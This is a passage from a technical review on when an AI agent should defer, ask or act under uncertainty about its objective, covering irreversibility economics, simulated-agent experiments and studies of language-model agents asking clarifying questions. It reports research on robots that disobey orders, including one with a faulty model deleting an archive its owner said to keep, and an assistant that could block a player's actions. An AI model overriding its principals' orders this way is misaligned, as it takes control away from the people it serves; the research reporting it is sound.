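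They also found that a test can be more valuable when other information may arrive anyway. The 2010 paper claims that this holds wherever testing has value, but the 2011 version limits the claim to cases in which testing preserves more. The archive fits the later version. The value of testing rises from 0.13 to 0.5 as λ rises from 0 to 25 per cent, and falls above 25 per cent, where the assistant would otherwise wait.

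Tests can also make an uncertain agent act more boldly than if it were certain of its mean objective. Suppose the worst case is −70, there is no gain from deleting a day early, and the owner never answers letters. The mean value of deletion is −0.4, so an assistant certain of the mean objective would keep the archive. The uncertain assistant deletes 44 per cent of it, because the chance that the owner reacts makes this worth 0.64 on average. If the owner treasures the records, the assistant has destroyed nearly half of them to find out. Moving the files to another folder might provoke the same reaction without lasting harm, if the assistant considers that option.

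### When delay also destroys something

Now suppose the owner is certain to answer overnight, but with probability $k$ the benefit of deletion will have vanished by then, perhaps because she is about to switch to a new file store. Waiting is worth $6.6(1-k)$, so the assistant should delete today if $k$ is above about 45 per cent. If it is also unsure whether she will answer, waiting is worth

$$(1-k)(2.6 + 4\lambda)$$

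With a 10 per cent chance that the benefit vanishes, the assistant needs at least a 35 per cent chance of an answer to justify waiting. With a 25 per cent chance it needs 55 per cent, and with a 40 per cent chance it needs 85 per cent. A moderate risk of losing the benefit and a moderate risk of getting no answer can therefore together justify deleting at once, even when neither would alone.

Delay may also do damage that nobody can repair. If an intruder is copying passwords from the archive, the assistant can't undo the overnight theft, just as it can't restore deleted records. Since waiting for a certain answer is worth 3 units more than deleting today, the assistant should delete at once if it expects the night's theft to do more than 3 units of harm.

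Climate economists have studied this conflict. Greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere and stay there for a long time, which seems to favor cutting emissions before anyone knows how harmful they are. But Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, points out that cutting emissions is also an irreversible choice, because nobody can recover the money spent on pollution control if the damage turns out to be slight.

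A small example shows how the two can favour opposite choices. Suppose a filter for a power plant costs 11 and lasts for two periods. Without it, the plant's emissions do damage worth 20 in each period with probability 0.3, and otherwise do none. If nobody will learn more, fitting the filter now costs 11 and never fitting it costs 12 on average, so the owners should fit it. If research will show after the first period whether the emissions are harmful, the owners can wait and fit the filter only if they are. Waiting then costs 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 11 = 9.3 on average, so they should wait and let the plant pollute in the meantime. But if the first period's emissions linger and do the same damage again in the second period, waiting costs 15.3 on average, and the owners should fit the filter now.

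For the climate, which effect is larger depends on the parameter values. Ulph and Ulph adapted an existing empirical model in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information lowers the best level of emission cuts today.

Irreversibility may also matter less than it seems because later choices can compensate for earlier ones. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, note that a society that has emitted too much can emit less afterwards. The irreversibility constrains it only if it would later want negative emissions, which they consider unlikely. But the assistant can't make up for deleting records by deleting fewer files later.

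### Epstein's condition

In the earlier example, the assistant could delete any share of the archive. It deleted 40 per cent today if it would learn nothing, and 27 per cent if it would learn the owner's wishes overnight. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a condition that determines whether the prospect of learning makes such a first step smaller or larger.

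Let $J(q, p)$ be the best value the assistant can expect from tomorrow if it deletes a share $q$ today and then believes with probability $p$ that the owner wants tidiness. Let $J_q$ be the rate at which this value changes as $q$ grows. Gollier and colleagues restate the condition in these terms. Any better information lowers the best first step if $J_q$ is concave in $p$ (its graph bends downwards) and raises it if $J_q$ is convex (its graph bends upwards).

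Better information spreads out tomorrow's beliefs without changing their average. An assistant that gives tidiness a probability of 50 per cent today will move to either 0 or 100 per cent tomorrow if it learns the answer, and will stay at 50 per cent if it learns nothing. If the effect of an extra deletion today on tomorrow's prospects is a concave function of those beliefs, its average falls as the beliefs spread out. The deletion then does more expected harm, so the assistant should delete fewer files today. If the function is convex, the assistant should delete more.

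In the example, a deleted share $q$ is worth $80pq - 50q^2$ per period on average. What the assistant can do tomorrow determines the shape of $J_q$:

| Options tomorrow | $J_q$ | Shape in $p$ | Best share to delete today, if it will learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete more, but not restore | min(0, 80p − 100q) | concave | 27% |
| Restore, but not delete more | max(0, 80p − 100q) | convex | 53% |
| Neither | 80p − 100q | straight line | 40% |
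| Both | 0 | constant | 40% |

An assistant that will learn nothing deletes 40 per cent in all four cases. One that expects to learn what the owner wants should delete more than that today if it has backups but its permission to delete expires tonight. Tomorrow it can restore the files if she values them, but it can't delete any more if she wants tidiness, so keeping a file is the irreversible choice. Similarly, in Kolstad's climate model, as Gollier and colleagues describe it, the level of emission control can't fall from one period to the next, which makes early precaution less attractive.

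Many models satisfy neither version of Epstein's condition. Ulph and Ulph show that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither, because today's emissions affect future welfare directly as well as limiting future choices. Salanié and Treich, in *Option Value and Flexibility*, identify every type of model in which the effect of learning has a definite direction. These include the classical models, but in general the effect is ambiguous.

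### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues asked when the prospect of learning makes a risk-averse society more careful today. In their model, a consumer uses $c_1$ units of a good today and $c_2$ units tomorrow, and the good may turn out to be toxic. A fraction δ of today's consumption is still harmful tomorrow, so her accumulated exposure is $C = \delta c_1 + c_2$. Each unit of exposure does damage $x$. She chooses $c_1$, learns something about $x$, and then chooses $c_2$, so as to maximize the expected value of

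$$u(c_1) + v(c_2 - xC)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ convert consumption into utility. Two quantities describe the shape of $v$. Absolute risk aversion, $A = -v''/v'$, measures how much she dislikes risk. Absolute prudence, $P = -v'''/v''$, measures how much more she would save if her future became riskier. If the damage has only two possible values, or if the risk is small, better information always leads her to consume less today if and only if

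$$P \ge 2A$$

For small risks, a short calculation shows where the factor of two comes from. Write $z = 1 - x$ for the net benefit of one unit of exposure, with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Tomorrow's consumption is then $w + zC$, where $w = -\delta c_1$ is the part that she settles today. Her best exposure tomorrow is about $m/(As^2)$, and at that exposure an extra unit of $w$ is worth about

$$v'(w)\left[1 + \frac{m^2}{s^2}\left(\frac{P}{2A} - 1\right)\right]$$

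Better information makes $m$ vary more around the same average, which raises the average of $m^2$. If $P$ is greater than $2A$, an extra unit of $w$ therefore becomes more valuable, and she should consume less today. If $P$ is less than $2A$, the extra unit becomes less valuable, and she should consume more today.

The −1 in the bracket reflects a wealth effect. Someone who will know more tomorrow can choose her exposure better and expects to be better off, so she has less reason to save for tomorrow. The term with $P$ reflects a precautionary effect. She will expose herself more after good news, which makes her future more variable as seen today. The prospect of learning makes her more careful only if the precautionary effect is stronger.

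This is a demanding condition. With the commonly used power utility functions, it holds only if relative risk aversion, γ, is at most 1. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. If γ is that high, better information is a reason to consume more today. They also prove that for utility functions outside the broader family that includes the power functions, whether better information raises or lowers consumption today always depends on the particular risk and the kind of information.

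They then added irreversibility by requiring that $c_2$ can't be negative, so the consumer can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. When $P$ is at least $2A$, the same conditions as before guarantee that better information leads to more caution. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, they compared no information with a message that shifted the probabilities of high and low damage from 50:50 to 70:30. The message reduced today's consumption from 10 to 4 without irreversibility, and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, the two effects worked against each other, so slightly better information lowered consumption at some levels of information and raised it at others.

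The archive assistant maximizes expected value, so it is risk-neutral. A designer might make it risk-averse to keep it from gambling with the owner's records, and it may then take less risk overall. But the result of Gollier and colleagues means that telling it to expect better information tomorrow could make it less careful today.

Economists disagree about how much these exceptions weaken the general case for keeping options open. In a book chapter on the precautionary principle, Gollier and Treich conclude that the case has a "weak economic basis" because of the other effects at work. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, similarly conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for higher or lower emissions today. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argue that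 expecting to learn favors flexibility in more cases than economists generally recognize. In their analysis, it does so whenever information is worth more to someone with more options, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. With power utility, a high γ implies that reluctance, so this exception is consistent with the result of Gollier and colleagues.

### What has to stay reversible

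Two common claims about deference seem to contradict each other. One is that an agent has the strongest reason to ask a person before an irreversible act. The other is that deference works only when mistakes can be undone, since people can't correct them otherwise.

The claims are about different times. For asking first to work, waiting has to be reversible, so that the agent can still act once it has the answer. The act itself may be final, and the answer is then worth more because there will be no later chance to correct a mistake. For correction afterwards to work, someone must be able to undo the act, but it doesn't matter whether the agent could have waited. For the archive, if the assistant is certain to learn the owner's wishes overnight and restoring the files is free, the values are:

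| | Deletion still possible tomorrow | Deletion possible only today |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion is final | Delete today 3.6, wait 6.6 | Delete today 3.6, wait 0 |
| The assistant can restore the files | Delete today 7.6, wait 6.6 | Delete today 7.6, wait 0 |

Asking first is best only in the top left cell. In both cells of the bottom row, the assistant acts and relies on later correction. In the top right cell, her answer comes too late to use, so the assistant acts on its mean objective and deletes the archive.

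A designer can avoid that situation by making either the delay or the deletion reversible. If the assistant's permission to delete lasts until the owner has answered, the value of its best plan rises from 3.6 to 6.6. Backups that cost nothing to restore raise it to 7.6.

But such backups help only if the owner notices the loss while they still exist. Suppose that, if she treasures the records, she notices in time with probability $n$. Deleting today is then worth $3.6 + 4n$. If the assistant could instead ask her, which is worth 6.6, it should delete today only if $n$ is above 75 per cent. For the second archive, where the possible loss is 634, $n$ would have to be above 98 per cent.

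## Experiments with simulated agents

In a simulation, researchers control what an agent can learn, who responds to it and which mistakes it cannot undo, so they can check whether an agent that has to infer its candidate objectives from evidence behaves as the proofs predict. The first of these experiments, in 2017, used small grid worlds with a few types of terrain. By 2025, researchers had trained an assistant for a building game with too many possible goals to list.

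### A robot that distrusts its reward function

In the lava experiment of *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues programmed the robot to treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. Let $\tilde\phi$ record how much of each terrain the robot crosses on Alice's maps if it follows her function $\tilde w$, and let $w$ be the weights that a candidate objective puts on each terrain. The robot assumes that

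$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\,w\cdot\tilde\phi/\beta}$$

where β again measures how much she errs. A candidate becomes more probable if the behavior that Alice's function produces on her own maps would score well under it, compared with what other functions would have produced. Her maps contain no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is 0, and the robot is as unsure about lava after reading her function as it was before.

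To act cautiously when it is uncertain about its objective, the robot samples candidate objectives according to their probabilities and takes the route with the highest worst-case score across the sample. Suppose it can reach the target in five steps, one of them across lava, or in nine steps around it. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, and the lava square is worth +8, 0 and −8 under the three sampled objectives. If the robot planned with the mean of these values, the short route would score −5 and the detour −9, so it would cross the lava. In the worst case, the short route scores −13 and the detour still scores −9, so the robot goes around.

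Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this robot with one that took Alice's function literally, on test maps that were 5 per cent lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and observed each square only as 50 numbers that depended on the terrain. The inferring robot entered lava less often than the literal one. Both did worse when Alice's function relied on a classifier that labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labeled lava as a target.

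Another version had two sensors that always agreed on the training maps. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot could end up on the lava, while the inferring robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the robot's doubt from that of the worst-case rule, because the literal robot had neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as readily as bad ones, so it would walk around a giant pot of gold. They expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to solving this.

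### What the worst case is measured from

The robot can look for the least favorable candidate once for the whole route or separately for each square. Suppose one candidate values lava at −8 and ice at +8, and another does the reverse. A route that crosses one square of each totals 0 under both candidates, so a robot that evaluates whole routes accepts it. A robot that evaluates each square separately counts −8 twice. Evaluating squares separately was much more reliable in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot has only a small sample of candidates. Evaluating each square requires only one sampled candidate that penalizes lava, whereas evaluating whole routes requires a single candidate that penalizes every dangerous terrain.

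A worst-case planner's choice also depends on which option is scored as 0. So far, keeping the archive has scored 0 under every candidate, and the planner keeps it. If the designer instead scores deletion as 0, keeping scores −10, −2 or +40. The worst case is then −10 for keeping and 0 for deletion, so the planner deletes the archive, even though nothing about the owner has changed. An expected-value maximizer deletes it under either scoring, because the mean for deletion is 2.6 higher in both.

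Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- If the robot's starting position counts as 0, it tends to stay where it is when its estimates vary widely.
- If the average terrain on the training maps counts as 0, it looks for routes like those it would have taken in training.
- It can also compare each route with all the others available on the same map.

The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and usually contained a familiar route. The researchers expected the right choice to depend on the situation. A designer who relies on worst-case planning therefore has to know in advance which option is safe. That is easy for an archive, but staying in place isn't safe for a car on a motorway.

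### Questions in batches

In 2019 Mindermann and colleagues added follow-up questions, in which a program showed a person several reward functions and asked which would produce the best behavior on one training map. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, asked such questions about batches of maps the agent encounters during deployment, each a grid of 12 by 12 squares. Liampas also tested a planner that used the mean of the agent's beliefs against several risk-averse planners, a comparison missing from the 2017 experiment.

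With a single map, the agent came close to the best possible behavior after about 50 answers but never identified the true reward function, because one map doesn't test every feature. With batches it needed between 10 and 30 answers, or about 40 when each new batch introduced two features absent from all earlier maps.

In this last experiment, while the agent was still very unsure, the rewards of the risk-averse planner's routes had about half the variance of the mean planner's. But the risk-averse planners also earned much less reward. They took very safe routes, and in the plotted examples they stayed close to the start instead of heading for the goal. Once the answers had removed the agent's uncertainty, the best risk-averse planner, which subtracted a small penalty for variance, did as well as the mean planner. The more heavily a planner penalized variance, the more it tended to ignore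 the goal. Liampas warns that with an extreme penalty, an agent might even choose a harmful act because it was certain of the reward.

In these experiments, the program asked a fixed number of questions per batch and picked each one for its expected information gain. The results therefore show how efficiently answers can reduce the agent's uncertainty, but not whether an agent would choose to ask. A person has to answer each question separately for every map. When Liampas applied one answer to the whole batch, the agent's beliefs never settled on a single reward function.

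### Robots that may disobey an order

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that gets an order from a person at every step, so it doesn't have to ask. The robot learns about the person's preferences from the orders and may disobey them. Like the agent in Good's theorem, it gets information and then chooses freely.

The autonomy advantage is the reward a robot expects to earn beyond what it would earn by following every order. The best robot acts on the mean of its beliefs about what the person wants, and its advantage is never negative because it can always choose to obey. The advantage also has an upper limit. If the best action earns 10 on average and the person's orders earn 8, the robot can gain at most 2 by disobeying. If the person never errs, the robot can gain nothing, so the best robot obeys every order.

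A robot whose estimate of a person's preferences converges to the truth eventually obeys only the orders that are already best. In simulations with ten options and ten features at each step, as the robot learned, it gained more from disobeying and obeyed less often. When people made more mistakes, the robot could gain more from disobeying them in the long run, but it learned more slowly, so at first it sometimes gained less.

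Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a faulty model, as Carey had done with a sign error. Suppose the assistant judges archives only by size and age, and the owner orders it to keep those that contain contracts. It can't represent her reason, so it treats these orders as slips and eventually deletes an archive she told it to keep. In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could earn less than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct model, but still eventually reached the full advantage.

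One reason a robot with too few features rejects some sensible orders is that it can follow an order only if some set of weights makes that order best. If the robot scores ten options on one feature, only the options with the highest and lowest scores can be best, so it rejects orders to choose any of the other eight from the start. With ten features and ten randomly drawn options, any option can be best.

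Milli and colleagues used this fact to build a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. If it often would have acted differently, its model probably lacks features, so it keeps obeying. Robots with this test did better than the others when features were missing and equally well when none were. They estimated the weights as those that make her orders most probable, ignoring their prior beliefs. Milli and colleagues found that this estimate also leads to the same acts whatever value of β the robot assumes, whereas the theoretically best robot can go wrong if it misjudges β.

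### Pessimism and a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that plans for bad cases and sometimes lets a mentor, such as a person, choose its next act. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world, including how the world produces reward. If it is 95 per cent pessimistic, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds 95 per cent, then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward in the worst of them. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It defers if the mentor would get more reward in that world than the agent would in its own worst case, by at least a random margin.

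Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, unless the mentor chooses the act that causes it. This holds even if the designers can't describe the event.

For example, suppose nobody has yet deleted an archive that its owner treasured. One of the agent's models matches the true world except that all reward stops forever once someone does. Until then, this model predicts every observation as well as the true model does, so no evidence can make it less probable relative to the true model. A pessimistic enough agent keeps it in its set of models, so the worst-case reward for such a deletion is 0. Real rewards are always above 0, so the agent takes another act whose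 worst case is above 0, or asks the mentor if there is none.

If κ is the level of pessimism, $w$ the initial probability of the true model, and $c$ the probability of the copy relative to the true model, the chance that the agent respects the precedent for its whole lifetime is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\kappa}{c\,w}$$

With $w = 0.1$ and $c = 0.01$, the agent must be 99.999 per cent pessimistic to guarantee a chance of 99 per cent. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period can raise $w$ and so reduce the pessimism required.

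The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true world must be among the models, and the mentor must be trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't restrict what the mentor does. The theorem also applies to welcome events, so the agent probably won't be the first to do something good either. Once an event has happened, the theorem no longer protects against it. Exact calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and the result about matching the mentor doesn't bound how long matching takes. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003, in which agents that planned for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Their own agent is less extreme because it ignores the least probable models.

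The pessimistic agent does more than copy the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an act worth 1 and an act worth 0.5, the agent eventually picks the better act more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### A building assistant that acts and then undoes

In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant uses a neural network to predict which block the player wants at each position and what the player will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of moves. At each step of the search, it takes account of the player's predicted move and averages the reward over the houses it considers possible at that point. It averages over objectives, as in the proof about the mean objective, but its plans allow for what it expects to learn from the player.

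The assistant made simulated players much more efficient. With the most realistic one, the player's actions fell from 245 to 179, and the pair completed 93 per cent of the house instead of 90. In a study with real people, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper.

The agent's behavior depended on how much it needed to know for each job. Digging out the foundations requires little knowledge of the house, so the agent did this as soon as the player had outlined them. Final decorations depend on details that only the player knows. When the agent guessed wrong, as with the wall that was too high, it undid the work after a correction.

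The scoring rule helps explain why the assistant builds before it is sure. A correct block earns +1 and a wrong one −1, but removing the wrong block earns the point back. If the assistant is 40 per cent sure of a block and will never learn more, the expected score for placing it is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the assistant should hold back. If the player's next moves will reveal a mistake in time to undo it, the expected score is +0.4, minus the value of the time spent undoing it. Mistakes in this game waste little more than time. A game with a block that nobody could remove would test whether the same method holds back when it should.

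The assistant never asks a question because the game only lets it move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a chat version in which one language model plays a person with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. They expect an assistant trained this way to ask clarifying questions, because it would be rewarded for the whole conversation.

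Some of their comparison assistants held back for other reasons. One was trained to predict the player's moves and acted only when it was confident, much like autocomplete in a code editor. It built 2 per cent of the house and saved the player about five actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks, so that it would build more. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because such an assistant gains by preventing the player from placing blocks and placing them itself.

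### Simulated people

All these results depend on how the person is simulated, and an agent can misread a person even when she chooses as well as she can. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person considered. If a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap ones, a robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes to pay more.

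In one grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed some lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it took her choice as evidence that she had rejected that route. It ended up less certain than a robot with the correct assumption and did worse by 0.67 points, where reaching the goal was worth 2. The extra uncertainty didn't protect the robot because it acted on the mean of its beliefs.

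In experiments with randomly chosen sets of options, a robot's wrong assumption about which options the person had usually made no difference to what it did. The worst losses came when the assumed and actual sets only partly overlapped and the best option was one the person didn't have. Freedman and colleagues also prove that if the person would make the same choice from either set, the effects of assuming too many options and assuming too few cancel out on average.

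Liampas's simulated person knew the true reward function and used it to answer. Liampas points out that a real person, like the agent, doesn't know this function and would find it hard to judge a reward function from its weights. The experiments in which an agent learned from such simulated answers confirm that the mechanism works when the answers are informative and the agent interprets them correctly. They don't establish whether real people's answers would meet that condition.

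Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by comparing eight simulated players with recordings of real ones. The two models that chose moves mainly for their reward were the worst at predicting what people did next. The worst of all, an approximation of the noisily rational human from the off-switch game, had built 79 per cent of the house after three minutes, while real players had built 25 per cent. The best simulated players combined planning with imitation of people and had built 25 or 26 per cent by then. Making them required recordings of five people over 18 building sessions.

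## Experiments on whether language-model agents ask before acting

Researchers built uncertainty about the objective into the simulated agents. A language-model agent has no component that clearly represents such uncertainty, and nobody has shown that training produces one. Experimenters therefore test whether the agent asks when its instructions are unclear or its next action is irreversible, as the theory would predict of an uncertain agent.

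### Whether language models act like expected-value maximizers

Some evidence suggests that a utility function can describe language models' choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested how well a single utility function explained each of 23 models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and the fit was better for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to each of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. However, these preferences did not work as incentives when the paper tested the models' behavior.

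A good fit may also be easier to get than it seems. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that must state its choice in one token (a word or part of a word) follows exactly the formula economists use for a person with noisy preferences, with the model's internal scores for the tokens in place of utilities. The noisily rational human in the off-switch game follows the two-option version of the same formula. One can therefore always describe a one-token model's choices as noisy maximization, so the test is whether its scores depend only on what is at stake. The study distinguishes responding coherently to economic content from ignoring economically irrelevant features, and a model can do the first without the second.

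Expected-value reasoning also keeps probabilities separate from stakes. A person's estimate of the chance of rain shouldn't change because her coat is expensive. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), the probabilities that models gave typically moved by 0.11 to 0.22 when the prompt also stated how serious errors would be. Repeating the original prompt moved them by 0.09 to 0.11. The difference is moderate, but it suggests that these models don't always hold a fixed belief and then weigh it against the stakes.

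An agent's uncertainty about its objective affects its choices only when it can learn more about that objective. Even a utility function that perfectly fit a model's choices therefore wouldn't show that the model is uncertain, so the useful experiments are those that let the model ask about its objective.

### Asking when it can only lose points

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could answer alone or consult an expert and use the expert's answer. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, whether it came from the model or the expert. Consulting the expert also reduced the score by a fixed fee and a penalty for waiting. The researchers varied the expert's stated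 accuracy and both deductions, which tested two of the conditions for deference, an informative answer and a small penalty for waiting.

Let $z$ be the model's probability of being right on its own, $a$ the expert's accuracy, $c_0$ the fee and $w$ the waiting cost. A model that maximizes its expected score consults the expert if

$$z < a - c_0 - w$$

Suppose the model is 65 per cent sure of its answer, the expert is right 80 per cent of the time and there is no fee. If the penalty for waiting is 0.1, consulting is worth 0.7 and the model should consult the expert, but if the penalty is 0.2, consulting is worth only 0.6 and the model should answer alone.

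At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model scores −0.5 if it consults the expert and the expert is right, but 0 if it answers on its own and is wrong. Consulting is therefore never worthwhile, whatever the chance that either is right, yet the seven models consulted the expert in 21 to 94 per cent of cases.

Six of the seven models consulted the expert more often when the penalty for waiting was highest than when there was none, by 4 to 15 percentage points. If the models aimed only for the right answer and ignored the points, the penalty should have made no difference. Wording also affected how often the models asked. When no points were at stake, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds made five of them ask more often, by up to 23 percentage points.

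The models asked more often when they were less confident. With no waiting cost, they consulted the expert on 38 to 98 per cent of the questions they were least sure of and 0 to 52 per cent of those they were most sure of. But the expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often they asked. When consulting was free and that accuracy rose from 60 to 95 per cent, the rule implied that asking should increase by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4 to +6.

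Part of the problem was that the models combined the numbers poorly. In a separate test without quiz questions, all seven models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5 per cent of the time. But they picked the better action in only 59 to 69 per cent of trials when given the accuracies and the penalty, and in 83 to 99.7 per cent when given both expected scores. When the researchers added score information to prompts with real questions, however, the models' own answers got worse.

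You et al. then tested eight models on 2,000 trivia questions, with a simple program instead of the model applying the rule and choosing between the model's answer and the expert's. The program scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models did when they decided for themselves when to ask. It did as well using a single accuracy figure for each model as it did using the model's confidence in each answer.

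The main experiment switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped with the arithmetic. But You and colleagues also ran a wider test of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the waiting cost of 1.5, 28 of the 46 clearly consulted the expert more than 5 per cent of the time, and 16 did so more than half the time. Many models therefore don't weigh the value of an answer against its cost, even when the prompt states both. The experiment concerns doubt about facts, so it can't show how models handle doubt about what a user wants.

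### Tasks with missing details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied how language-model agents handle uncertainty about what the user wants. The researchers took 500 real software problems, each with a full description and automatic tests of the solution, and had a language model rewrite the descriptions with much less detail. Six models then worked as coding agents on the vague versions. In one setting they had to ask questions of a simulated user, who knew the full description and answered only from it, and in another they could not ask.

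Asking questions raised the share of problems solved by up to 74 per cent over the setting where agents could not ask. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 per cent as many problems as it did with the full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest agent, solved 54 per cent as many.

In this experiment the simulated user's answers were informative, a question took only one turn, and the agents had not yet committed to anything. An expected-value maximizer that was unsure what the user wanted would therefore have asked. But the agents almost never asked unless explicitly told to interact. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that current training rewards finishing the task too much and using a person's answers too little.

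They also tested whether better prompts would help. Each agent received either a complete or a vague task description, along with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, the moderate one told the agent to check carefully that it had all the information, and the strong one said that asking was critical to success. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of vague tasks on which the agent failed to ask, and the second is the percentage of complete tasks on which it asked needlessly.

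| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 42 / 10 | 18 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 9 / 24 | 10 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 / 0 | 90 / 2 | 66 / 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31 / 30 | 83 / 8 | 94 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 9 / 95 | 6 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Under the strong prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4 became better both at asking when information was missing and at not asking when nothing was. Llama asked on nearly every task, whether or not anything was missing, so a user couldn't tell from its questions which tasks were unclear. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked many more useful questions but also more needless ones, Deepseek asked less the more the prompt encouraged asking, and Qwen never asked. Prompting for caution therefore usually changed how many questions an agent asked without making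 it much better at telling when one was needed.

The agents also differed in what they asked. When made to ask, Qwen asked the user about six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four, but they got nearly the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Deepseek often asked about technical details that a user wouldn't know.

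These are older models, and a simulated user is probably more cooperative than a real one. Newer agents still have the same difficulty. *CONTRA* (2026) tested coding agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of five questions. It reports that models often miss necessary questions when they are simply prompted to decide whether to ask. Its own method searches widely for possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. For all four agents, this method had the best combined score for asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones.

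Training can also make questions more useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask task-relevant questions that a user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's performance on vague software tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. As in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study, a simulated user gave the answers.

In You and colleagues' quiz, training three models to consult the expert at the right times reduced the points they lost through bad decisions by 59 to 87 per cent. It also made them more likely to decide differently in situations where the accuracy and the costs differed but consulting had the same expected score. So the training did not teach them to compare expected scores consistently.

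### Choosing a question by what its answer is worth

Other researchers add an explicit calculation to the agent. One version uses expected information gain. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a method by Deng and colleagues that selects the question

$$q^* = \arg\max_q I(\theta;\, A_q \mid h)$$

Here θ is what the user wants, $A_q$ is the user's answer to question $q$, $h$ is the interaction so far, and $I$ is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about θ. The agent asks $q$ only if this reduction exceeds the cost of the interaction.

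Bits of information and minutes of a person's time have no natural common unit. The most valuable question for the archive's owner was whether she treasures the records, but it was also the least informative, at 0.47 bits. If the designer had the assistant ask only questions that yield more than 0.5 bits, it would never ask that question, but would be willing to ask one that couldn't change its decision.

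Some newer methods therefore estimate the value of the answer. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) assigns probabilities to the possible meanings of an ambiguous request. It then simulates asking the user and acting on the answer, and compares this with acting at once and possibly being corrected afterwards. It chooses the better option after subtracting a penalty for asking. This comes close to Russell's proposal, because the system has explicit candidate objectives and the language model only supplies and updates them.

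Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a similar rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The usual alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, requires hand-tuning for each task and ignores the stakes. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without any tuning, with an advantage of up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high.

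The value of an answer also depends on whether the agent uses it well. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, Qwen solved 52 per cent of the problems for which it had asked the user where the relevant files were, and 55 per cent of the others. The problems on which it asked may have been harder, but it also often searched the code for the files again after the user had told it where they were.

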